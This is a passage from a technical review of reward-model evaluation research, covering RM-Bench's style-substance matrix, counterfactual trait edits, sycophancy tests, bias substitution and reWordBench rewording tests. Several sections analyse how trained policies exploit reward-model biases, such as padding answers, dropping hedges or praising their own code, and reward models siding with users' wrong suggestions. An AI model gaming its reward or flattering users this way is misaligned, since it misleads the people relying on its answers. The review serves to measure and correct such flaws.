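Shen and colleagues also tried to make the reward models more consistent. They replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, and averaged each reward with the rewards of similar training examples. Together these raised response consistency from 53.6% to 57.3%. Training on extra examples in the same format as the test raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, though the gain would be smaller on a test in an unfamiliar format. Held-out agreement rose by only one point, to 76.6%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed most of the change.

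The team then trained two chatbots from LLaMA-7B to answer questions from Stack Exchange, one using the standard reward model and the other using a more consistent one. On 500 questions, people rated the second chatbot's answers as more useful, with an average of 57.8% against 50.9%. On a separate set of tasks, GPT-4 also gave the second chatbot higher average scores out of 10, with 3.89 against 3.44 for single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 for longer exchanges.

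It is unclear why the second chatbot did better. Contrast Instructions measures whether a response fits its prompt, but relevance ratings hardly differed (92.4% for the standard chatbot and 92.2% for the second) because both stayed on topic. Factuality was also about the same. The team trained only one chatbot with each reward model, so some of the difference in usefulness may be variation between training runs, which the paper's significance test doesn't account for. The main text and the appendix also differ on which of the improved reward models the second chatbot used.

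### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test whether a reward model detects a mistake in an otherwise relevant answer, which Contrast Instructions can't test. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair except those for harmful requests, which make up about a fifth of the items.

| Part | Items | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | Accurate answer | The answer with an error inserted by prompting |
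| Maths | 529 | Solution with the right final answer | Another attempt with a wrong answer |
| Code | 228 | Program that passes its tests | Another attempt that fails them |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | Helpful answer | Refusal, written under an overcautious instruction |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | Refusal | Harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |

The paper's text gives 183 chat items, but its table of dataset statistics gives 129. The published scores fit 183. For example, one model scored 33.88%, which is 186 correct out of the 549 comparisons that 183 items would produce. No whole number of correct answers gives that percentage with 129 items.

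GPT-4o made the maths and code errors by itself, and they can be hard to spot. One prompt asks for a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong response uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed version of this response also includes the incorrect claim that the function rounds halves away from zero.

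For harmful requests, RM-Bench uses two different models to write the responses, so style can differ along with content, which the benchmark was meant to avoid. The safety pairs are also generally easier, since a refusal and an answer differ in almost every sentence.

### The style-substance matrix

GPT-4o usually writes long answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues kept these originals and prompted GPT-4o to produce two more versions, a detailed one without the formatting and a concise summary of that version. Each item therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, and pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives nine comparisons.

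| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Number the styles 1, 2 and 3 from concise to Markdown, and let $a_{ij}$ be the share of items on which the reward model scores the correct response in style i above the wrong response in style j. Then

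$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21} + a_{31} + a_{32}}{3}, \quad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11} + a_{22} + a_{33}}{3}, \quad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{23}}{3}$$

In Easy comparisons, the correct response has the richer style. In Hard comparisons, it has the plainer style, and in Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style. A model that always preferred the richer style would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, for an average of about 50%. A model that guessed at random would have the same average but would score about 50% on all three.

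One of the paper's examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. It illustrates superposition, in which a system is in two states at once. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model, scored three descriptions of it:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
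| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The error lowered the reward by 0.01, and the extra seven words raised it by 0.19. But all three rewards are close. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to this model, the longer wrong answer would be preferred to the correct one only 54% of the time. The example is better evidence that the model failed to detect the error than that it strongly rewards length.

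### Scores in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table includes the one with the highest average and some that show how differently the models responded to style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
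| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu-2.5-13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The paper's best-known result is the Skywork model's 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Several other leading models scored slightly above 50%. Skywork's Hard scores were much lower than 46.6% in three of the four domains: 33.9% on Chat, 28.4% on Maths and 30.7% on Code. The overall figure weights the domains equally, so it must have been raised by a score of about 93% on Safety.

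By a rough estimate, detail and formatting affected the Skywork model's rewards on Chat somewhat more than the factual error did. The estimate assumes that the gap between the correct and wrong responses' rewards follows a bell curve and that the richer style adds a fixed amount. The Normal score of 80.0% then implies that being correct was worth 0.84 standard deviations on average. The Easy and Hard scores, 94.7% and 33.9%, imply that the richer style was worth about 1.0.

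BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM did best when the correct response had the richer style, and SOLAR when it had the plainer one. The Tulu model was close to ranking by style alone. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compared language models by voting for the responses they preferred. A reward model trained on 60,000 examples from that data learned very little about which of two similarly styled answers was correct.

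Liu and colleagues also tested models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's implied reward for a response depends on how much more probable it makes that response than the original model did. On four training datasets, this implied reward was 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. When the team left out the original model's probabilities, the implied reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on all four.

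Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness separately from verbosity, but this didn't solve the problem either. Its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only on the safety items. On maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

### What the rewrites change besides style

The matrix measures the effect of style only if the rewrites preserve content, and they often don't. In the Schrödinger example, the plain version omits the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, which the Markdown version describes. Across the safety items, correct responses averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without. Removing formatting marks would not cut a text by more than half, so GPT-4o must also have cut words.

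The concise versions lose even more. Correct chat answers averaged 423 tokens with Markdown and 40 after summarizing, so a Hard comparison can set a correct two-sentence answer against a wrong one with ten times as much information. RM-Bench counts the correct answer as better. That is reasonable if the error concerns the main point, but if it concerns a side detail, some readers would get more from the longer answer. Liu and colleagues describe checking the chat responses before rewriting them, so a summary may have dropped the error without anyone noticing.

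Even the Normal chat comparisons aren't quite balanced in length. The wrong detailed answers averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, with a similar gap between the Markdown versions. A reward model that favors longer answers would therefore lose some accuracy on Normal too, and the loss might look like an inability to detect errors.

### Judging by the difference that matters

Generative reward models released since 2025 have raised the average on RM-Bench, though unevenly. Chen and colleagues report these scores:

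| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-4B | 71.2 | 73.8 | 60.3 | 91.0 | 74.1 |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |

The largest gains over the 2024 models are in maths, where writing out the reasoning probably helps a judge find the mistake. JudgeLRM reached 86.4% in maths but only 54.2% on Chat. Chen and colleagues claim the best results for RightDiff, their own model, but the table they compare it with omits some strong competitors, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Liu and colleagues had already recorded 78.6% on Chat for SOLAR in 2024.

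A judge may pick the correct response for a bad reason, such as its length, and accuracy can't reveal this. RightDiff addresses the problem by having the model first list the differences between two responses, quote the evidence, and mark each difference as material or immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each, and gives a verdict. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

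A larger language model wrote the training examples in separate steps. When it wrote the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses. This was meant to stop it from choosing a winner first and inventing criteria to fit. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the correct winner and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ measures how well the differences and criteria match a reference list. A correct verdict that fully matches two of three reference points scores about 0.67, and a wrong verdict scores 0. The number of claims that count is limited to the number of reference points, and each claim can match only one point. When the team removed the limit on claims, the model's list grew from 3.3 to 8.1 differences per pair.

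The comparison with a model trained only on correct verdicts is the most informative part of the study.

| Training of the 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding correct verdicts | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then rewarding verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts raised its RewardBench score but lowered its RM-Bench score, and nearly doubled the share of verdicts without matching evidence. This is consistent with the model having learned shortcuts that work on RewardBench but fail when the worse response has the more appealing style. Chen and colleagues don't report Easy and Hard scores separately, so their results can't confirm that style caused the drop.

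The last column also depends on other language models, since one wrote the reference lists and another judged the matches. The full version of RightDiff was also trained on almost the same measure. A low figure therefore shows that the model's stated reasons resemble the reference, but it doesn't show that the model used those reasons to reach its verdict.

Chen and colleagues also used RightDiff to choose preference pairs for training a policy with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the trained policy beat a GPT-4 baseline 47.1% of the time, or 42.5% after a correction for length. They interpret its corrected score, the highest among the policies compared, as a sign of resistance to length shortcuts. But the correction raised the untrained policy's win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%, so some of the gain from training probably came from longer answers. A policy trained with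 an older Skywork reward model had a smaller drop after the correction, from 44.8% to 41.5%.

### Reducing a style bias with the matrix

A developer can also use the matrix as a training target, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet did in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). They started with a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and 74,508 public preference pairs. They aimed to reduce the model's style bias by giving some pairs more weight and others less, without collecting new ones.

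To find the weights, the team sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the data well. They then measured whether the copies with a lower loss on a particular training pair also tended to have a lower loss on Easy, Normal or Hard. For training pair j and split i, they computed

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the training pair and L the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on that split. The team chose weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, then trained the model again. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, and for these the team swapped the winner and loser.

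| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted by difficulty and domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Each row averages five training runs. The simpler reweighting raised Hard by 14.2 points, lowered Easy by 14.0, and lowered Normal slightly. The average moved by half a point, so it doesn't show that the new model relied less on style. The model was no better at detecting errors, but the change could still be worthwhile, because a policy in training can exploit a bias towards style by making every answer longer.

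The gain on Hard is also not a held-out result, because the team used losses on RM-Bench to choose the weights. RewardBench 2 provides a partial check, but the team also consulted it when choosing the settings.

The changes varied widely by domain. On Chat, Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9% while Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so accuracy no longer depended much on which response had the richer style. On Code, all three scores changed by less than a point. The original model's Normal score there was 52.2%, so it could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones, and reducing a style bias can't give it that ability.

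On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, meaning the model more often scored unnecessary refusals above helpful answers. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the losing response was a short refusal. Training on such pairs discourages a reward model from favoring refusals, but it also leads the model to favor longer responses, so correcting for length probably weakens both effects.

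Wang and colleagues found that their weights mostly corrected for length. The weights were lower when the winner was much longer than the loser or had more lists or headings, but among pairs of similar length, the link with formatting almost disappeared. The Hard score can't separate the effects of length and formatting, because it averages comparisons that differ in length, formatting or both. Reporting the nine cells separately would help, though even in the cells that compare plain text with Markdown, the responses differ in length.

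## Adding one trait to a text and measuring the change in reward

A researcher can measure how length alone affects a reward by rewriting a response to be longer, changing nothing else, and comparing the two rewards. This rewrite is called a counterfactual edit. Researchers have also used such edits to make responses more agreeable, more technical, vaguer or more list-like. These edits measure how much one trait raises or lowers the reward, whereas the style-substance matrix counts correct rankings.

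### Why natural comparisons mislead

It is easier to compare the average rewards of existing long and short responses, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length. People who write long answers may also know more about the subject or take more care, so the difference in reward may include those effects too. Collecting more responses would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

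Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which negative texts happen to contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment would appear to dislike negative texts. What the researchers want to measure is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\,\big]$$

Here y(1) and y(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the trait. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so someone has to write the other.

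### Rewriting twice

A language model can write the missing version cheaply, but it also changes things other than the trait. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos even when instructed to change only the trait. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of correcting the typos.

Reber and colleagues' remedy is to have the language model rewrite the text a second time, to reverse the change in the trait, and then to compare the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so the typos no longer affect the difference. Let $\text{Re}_1$ be a rewrite that adds the trait and $\text{Re}_0$ one that removes it. For a response that already has the trait, the estimated effect is

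$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}_1(\text{Re}_0(y))\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}_0(y)\big)$$

and for a response without it,

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}_1(y)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}_0(\text{Re}_1(y))\big)$$

The next table shows invented rewards for two answers to the same question. Answer 1 is long and carefully written, and Answer 2 is short and full of typos.

| | Original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
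|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3.0 (long) | 2.8 (short) | 3.0 (long) |
| Answer 2 | 1.0 (short, with typos) | 2.2 (long, no typos) | 2.0 (short, no typos) |

Comparing the two originals suggests that length adds 2.0 points to the reward. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.2 for Answer 1 and 1.2 for Answer 2, or 0.7 on average. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2 for both answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.2 means a 55% preference for the longer version, while 2.0 would mean 88%.

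Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a trait that should have no effect on the score. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. With a single rewrite, the vowel would appear to lower the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the other two estimates became steadily worse.

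The method is sure to work if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the trait, and if those changes affect the reward equally with and without the trait. Correcting typos probably meets both conditions, but they are harder to meet when the trait is length. A language model that shortens a long answer may drop facts that it can't restore when it lengthens the answer again, so the comparison measures the effect of padding. If the original answer is short, the model may add new facts when it first lengthens it, so the comparison also measures the effect of information. The result can therefore depend on whether the researcher starts with long or short answers.

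For several leading reward models, comparing natural texts gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. One reward model was built partly to correct the length bias of an earlier one, but it was less of an improvement than comparing natural texts implied.

### When a preference is a fault

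Longer answers are sometimes better because they explain more, and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, so a reward model that scores longer answers or lists higher isn't necessarily biased. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a debiased reward model as one whose reward stays the same when only an irrelevant factor changes, and it treats length as such a factor. This is a sensible requirement if the extra words add nothing. But the paper's training method pushes the rewards of short and long responses towards the same distribution. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, this would remove some of the reward that reflects their quality.

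Judging a reward model's preference to be a fault requires a standard other than the model itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgment as that standard in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They made 100 pairs of responses for each of five traits, with GPT-4o rewriting every response twice. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. They then tested four reward models trained on the same public preference data from the developers of the Skywork models. The table shows how often reward models and human majorities chose the response with more of the trait.

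| Trait | What the edit does | Reward models choose it | People choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Organizes the answer as a list | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | Makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | Makes the answer longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | Adds technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user and validates their view | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

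Two of these rates are misleading without the human column. The 89.5% for lists is not evidence of a strong bias, since people chose lists about as often. People chose the technical version only a fifth of the time, so the 47.5% for jargon suggests a bias toward it, even though that rate is close to half.

Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the structure pairs and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. If people and reward models had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon had little to do with what people preferred. On structure, independent choices would have produced about 19% disagreement, so most of the agreement there arises because people and reward models both nearly always chose the list.

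The human labels are unreliable for some traits. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Tie votes also lower the score, but some of the disagreement between reward models and people on these traits must come from unreliable labels. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the annotators for that trait were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The vagueness edit also changes more than one thing, because it is meant to produce a broad overview, while the reverse edit is meant to add depth on one aspect.

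Language models used as judges favored sycophantic responses much more clearly. They chose the more agreeable response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### How much comes from the training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time.

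They conclude that reward models turn weak patterns in the labels into strong preferences, but the figures for these two traits don't clearly show this. The reward models chose jargon slightly less often on the edited pairs than the labels did in training, and they chose lists about as often as people did. For jargon, the larger gap is between the training labels and the people who judged the edited pairs. Technical terms may appear alongside expert knowledge in ordinary data, which would make the jargon look better than it is.

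The claim has more support for the other traits. Across all five, the correlation between having more of the trait and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation was about the same in the training labels as in people's choices on the edited pairs. A reward model that had copied the labels would not favor long and vague answers as much as these models did.

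The team then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the trait, added it to the losing response, and trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per trait. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait | Change in how often the model chooses the trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
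| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Averaged over the five traits, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. After the length training, the models chose longer answers less often, which brought them closer to the human average, but they agreed with people on individual pairs hardly more than before. The reward models had already matched people on structure, so training them against lists could only move them away. Average RewardBench scores barely changed and would not have shown which corrections worked.

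### Tests with a known correct answer

Most people can share a taste for lists or flattery, so a reward model can match their preferences without ranking text by quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) mostly used questions with known answers instead of human preferences. They tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model.

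To test the effect of length, the team took school maths problems and prepared a correct solution averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or wordy. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct solution more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer models preferred it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. However, only the wordy solution went through an extra rewrite, and the paper describes checking the answers before that step, so errors or other traces of the rewrite could explain part of the drop.

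Uncertainty was easier to add cleanly. The team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the expression of uncertainty, the rewards should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C + U) \ge r(I + U) \ge r(I)$$

All five models usually scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, contrary to the last part of this ordering. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

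Fein and colleagues found two further biases. The reward models favored some answer positions in multiple-choice lists, with differences of 2% to 28%. They also gave slightly higher or lower rewards to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations between resemblance and reward averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

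To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message and left the responses unchanged. They kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. They then measured how often it scored the suggested option highest when the suggestion was wrong and when it was correct.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (ideally 0%) | Agrees with a correct suggestion (ideally 100%) |
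|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Even the best model switched to the suggested wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly, and AllenAI-Llama-8B did so on more than half.

The team kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, reasoning that following the user can be sensible when a model can't identify the correct answer itself. Every model therefore scored 100% on these questions without a suggestion, so each figure below 100% in the second column means that a correct suggestion made the model do worse. Sycophancy can't explain that drop. Adding a sentence seems to disturb some models whatever its content, which probably also accounts for part of the first column, especially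 for DeBERTa. A control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the suggestion would help to separate this effect from sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy edit makes a response more agreeable in tone, often on matters of opinion. Their reward models chose the edited responses no more often than people did. A reward model can therefore favor an agreeable tone no more than people do and still reward responses that endorse a user's factual mistake, so a developer needs to test for both.

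Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted the part of each activation along that direction. This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and the position bias in some models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of its original 70.1%. The method failed for sycophancy because the models also became less likely to agree with correct suggestions.

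### Finding traits that nobody suspected

A researcher who tests a list of traits can only find biases on the list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose traits to test. It receives a prompt and two responses, along with which response the reward model scored higher, and suggests traits that might explain the difference, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps.

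Another language model then tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the reward. Requiring both results protects against some rewriting errors. For example, if the rewriter always improves the prose, the first reward will rise for the wrong reason, but the second will probably rise too, so the suggestion will fail the test.

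He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer further. For the FsfairX reward model, 48.4% of their best explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, independently of the others, 25% of suggestions would pass. The trained explainer does better than that, but more than half of its suggestions still fail, so none should be believed without testing.

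From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the team identified six possible biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or formal wording
- repeating details from the user's message
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Passing the tests shows only that a feature affects the reward. Some features that RM-Mistral-7B rewards, such as answering the question directly, are real improvements, and the team relied partly on a language model to decide which ones were biases. That decision can be difficult. One example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction about a model's accuracy. Stating confidence could be useful, but the problem here is that the range is made up, with nothing in the prompt to support it.

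The team then added these features to losing responses and trained three reward models on the new pairs. For FsfairX, accuracy on RewardHackBench, a set of pairs designed to exploit reward models' weaknesses, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain came from additional training. The new pairs had a larger advantage over ordinary data on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where they raised the score from 62.6 to 70.4 and ordinary data raised it to 65.1.

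### When correcting one bias creates another

A correction can succeed on edited pairs and still harm the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the reward while training a small Llama chat model:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \, \frac{n}{100}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and λ was 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting. Raising the penalty from λ = 0 to λ = 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable sign of whether its answers were right.

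Policies trained without the length penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because when training can no longer raise the reward through length, it does so through confidence instead. This fits the finding that reward models penalize hedged answers, since deleting a hedge would avoid both that penalty and the one on length. But the experiment doesn't rule out that accuracy fell for another reason. A policy that writes less may leave out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence.

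Penalizing length could also encourage sycophancy, because sycophantic responses can be shorter. The researchers examined 14,375 language-model responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the prompt and the model. However, the trained policies showed no significant increase in sycophancy.

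Even the targeted bias may remain after a correction appears to remove it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. When they pooled all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But policy training compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

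The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has been replaced or overcorrected, even if the score uses the texts' true quality. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test texts the same and varies only the policy at the start of training. Every score on the texts is then identical, but the trained policies turn out differently. The researchers recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two different policies, by best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the output along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

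## Rewording tests that should leave the ranking unchanged

If someone adds typos to both a good answer and a bad one, the reward model should still rank the good one higher. Rewording tests make harmless changes like this to both responses, and sometimes to the prompt, then check whether the ranking stays the same. They complement tests that use pairs with different meanings, which check whether the model's scores reflect the differences that matter.

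A model can be perfectly stable without being able to rank text. If it ignored its input and gave every text the same reward, no rewording could affect it. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy along with stability. The drop in accuracy doesn't fully measure stability either, because rankings that change from right to wrong can cancel out those that change from wrong to right. For example, two models could give these results on 100 pairs:

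| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after rewording | 78 | 66 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong before and after | 20 | 8 |
| Accuracy before | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after | 78% | 78% |
| Same ranking both times | 98% | 74% |

Both models lose two points of accuracy, but Model 2 reverses its ranking on 26 pairs and Model 1 on only two.

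### How reWordBench changes its texts

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Nine use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or adding a random Twitter handle at the end. Ten imitate natural noise, including paraphrases, typos and errors from converting text to speech and back. The other nine apply only to particular kinds of items, such as code or maths.

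In one item, the instruction is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. In the paraphrased version, the instruction is to name two species that inhabit the sea, and the better response is "Shark and dolphin". In the version with typos, the better response is "Dolphin anw shark". The same response follows the instruction in all three versions.

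The team tested ten leading models from the December 2024 RewardBench rankings, seven scalar and three generative. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for two scalar models and one generative model.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama (8B) | InternLM2-Reward (20B) | Skywork-Critic (70B, generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91 → 92% | 92 → 91% | 95 → 95% |
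| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87% | 88 → 82% | 92 → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75% | 88 → 80% | 92 → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59% | 88 → 53% | 92 → 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93% | 96 → 94% | 99 → 99% |
| "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22% | 96 → 56% | 99 → 42% |

Paraphrasing lowered all three models' accuracy more than typos did, even though a paraphrase is usually easier to read. Adding the same code comment to both programs had little effect, but adding opposite comments pushed two of the models below chance. Because these comments affected the rewards without changing what the programs do, a policy trained on the rewards might learn to praise its own code.

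Unlike the other changes in the table, opposite comments favor the worse response. A model that fails this test can be misled by a feature unrelated to quality, while failing on paraphrases shows that its ranking depends on the exact wording.

A small drop can also mean that a model was barely better than chance to begin with. The accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B, for example, fell only from 55% to 53% on one maths test. On another set of items, adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%, which is as much a sign of instability as a drop would be.

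Wu and colleagues also found that the scalar model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations. This is weaker evidence of a changed ranking than it sounds, because three of the seven scalar models had a rounded accuracy of 92% on the full set of original items, so small changes could easily reorder them.

### Comparing rankings instead of rewards

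A stricter test would require a text to keep the same reward after rewording. But many changes affect quality slightly. Ten quotation marks on each side make an answer uglier, so a lower reward would be reasonable. If both responses have the same marks, however, the better one should still win. Wu and colleagues therefore require

$$\mathbb{1}\big[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)\big] = \mathbb{1}\big[r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l)\big]$$

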